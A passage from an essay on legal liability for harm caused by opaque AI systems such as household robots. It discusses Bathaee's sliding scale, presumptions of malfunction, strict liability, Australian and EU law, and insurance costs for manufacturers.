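The lawyer Yavar Bathaee argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) that opacity undermines two ideas that much of the law depends on. Courts infer intent from what people did and knew, but the developers of an opaque system may not have intended or expected what it does. Courts also often limit liability to foreseeable harm, and developers may be unable to foresee the harm such a system will cause. Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. The usual tests would remain for systems that people can understand and supervise, and an injured person would have to prove less as a system became less transparent and more autonomous. The robot's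 owner would benefit because the robot was opaque and working alone, but the court would have to decide how opaque it was.

Hiller and Sewell (2025), in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction*, propose a rebuttable presumption that applies when someone uses an opaque, advanced AI system to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor would then have to explain the decision. This goes further than the EU directive, under which opacity helps only a claimant who also shows that a defect or causal link is likely. Hiller and Sewell develop their proposal for discrimination, using a hiring case. A robot's path across a kitchen is not obviously a "consequential decision". The manufacturer might also be unable to explain the decision honestly, and the presumption would then amount to automatic liability unless courts accepted test results instead.

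A simpler rule would make manufacturers liable for all harm their opaque systems cause, whether or not the systems are defective. Lawyers call ordinary product liability "strict" because the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove a defect. Under the broader rule, the owner would have to prove only that the robot injured her. The manufacturer would have to pay even if its robots were much safer than people, whereas a person who spilled soup on a guest would normally have to pay only if they had been careless. The rule could therefore discourage some products that reduce injuries overall.

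Australian law already treats software as goods and defines a safety defect by the safety people are generally entitled to expect. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues for rebuilding this test around what is distinctive about defects in AI systems. Nguyen would also count AI-related services as components, revise who qualifies as a manufacturer, and let people claim for more kinds of damage. The economic argument is that developers can prevent harm at lower cost because they know more about their systems than consumers do and control the updates. Opacity weakens the claim about knowledge, since developers may not know why a model fails, but they are still the only ones who can retrain it.

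### Cost, innovation and readable products

German businesses objected to their country's version of the EU directive, according to heise online's *Update for liability law*. Two industry associations feared that disclosure would expose source code and design data. The chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association criticised what they saw as a reversal of the burden of proof for complex products. Medical device makers warned of a wave of lawsuits, and observers expected higher insurance premiums and less experimentation with AI. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig replied that products are becoming more complex and that injured people need an easier way to prove their claims.

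The cost per unit depends on how often the product causes harm and how many units the claims are spread over. Suppose a manufacturer has a million robots in use, one in 10,000 injures someone each year, and an average claim costs €20,000. The manufacturer pays €2 million a year, or €2 per robot. A start-up with 1,000 such robots expects one injury in ten years, but a single severe injury costing €2 million would come to €2,000 per robot and could bankrupt the company.

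Insurance can spread that risk, but the insurer has to estimate it. If the start-up's robots have run for a year without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 robots a year under the 3/n rule, 30 times the rate in the example. An insurer that can't learn more from the model's weights may base its premium on that higher rate. Bathaee opposes general strict liability partly because large companies can bear such costs more easily than small ones. However, if the company isn't liable, the injured owner bears the cost of the injury instead.

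The law may also hold readable products to a stricter standard than opaque ones. Imagine a second robot that injures people as often as the first, but follows a written rule to ignore obstacles less than a metre high. The owner's expert can find that rule, explain why it is dangerous and offer a corrected version as the reasonable alternative design. The maker of the neural network may escape liability for the same behaviour because nobody can identify a faulty rule. Manufacturers would then have a reason to prefer the opaque design, even where a readable one worked equally well. Courts can reduce this advantage by comparing how the two robots behave, and by presuming a defect when opacity prevents the owner from proving one.
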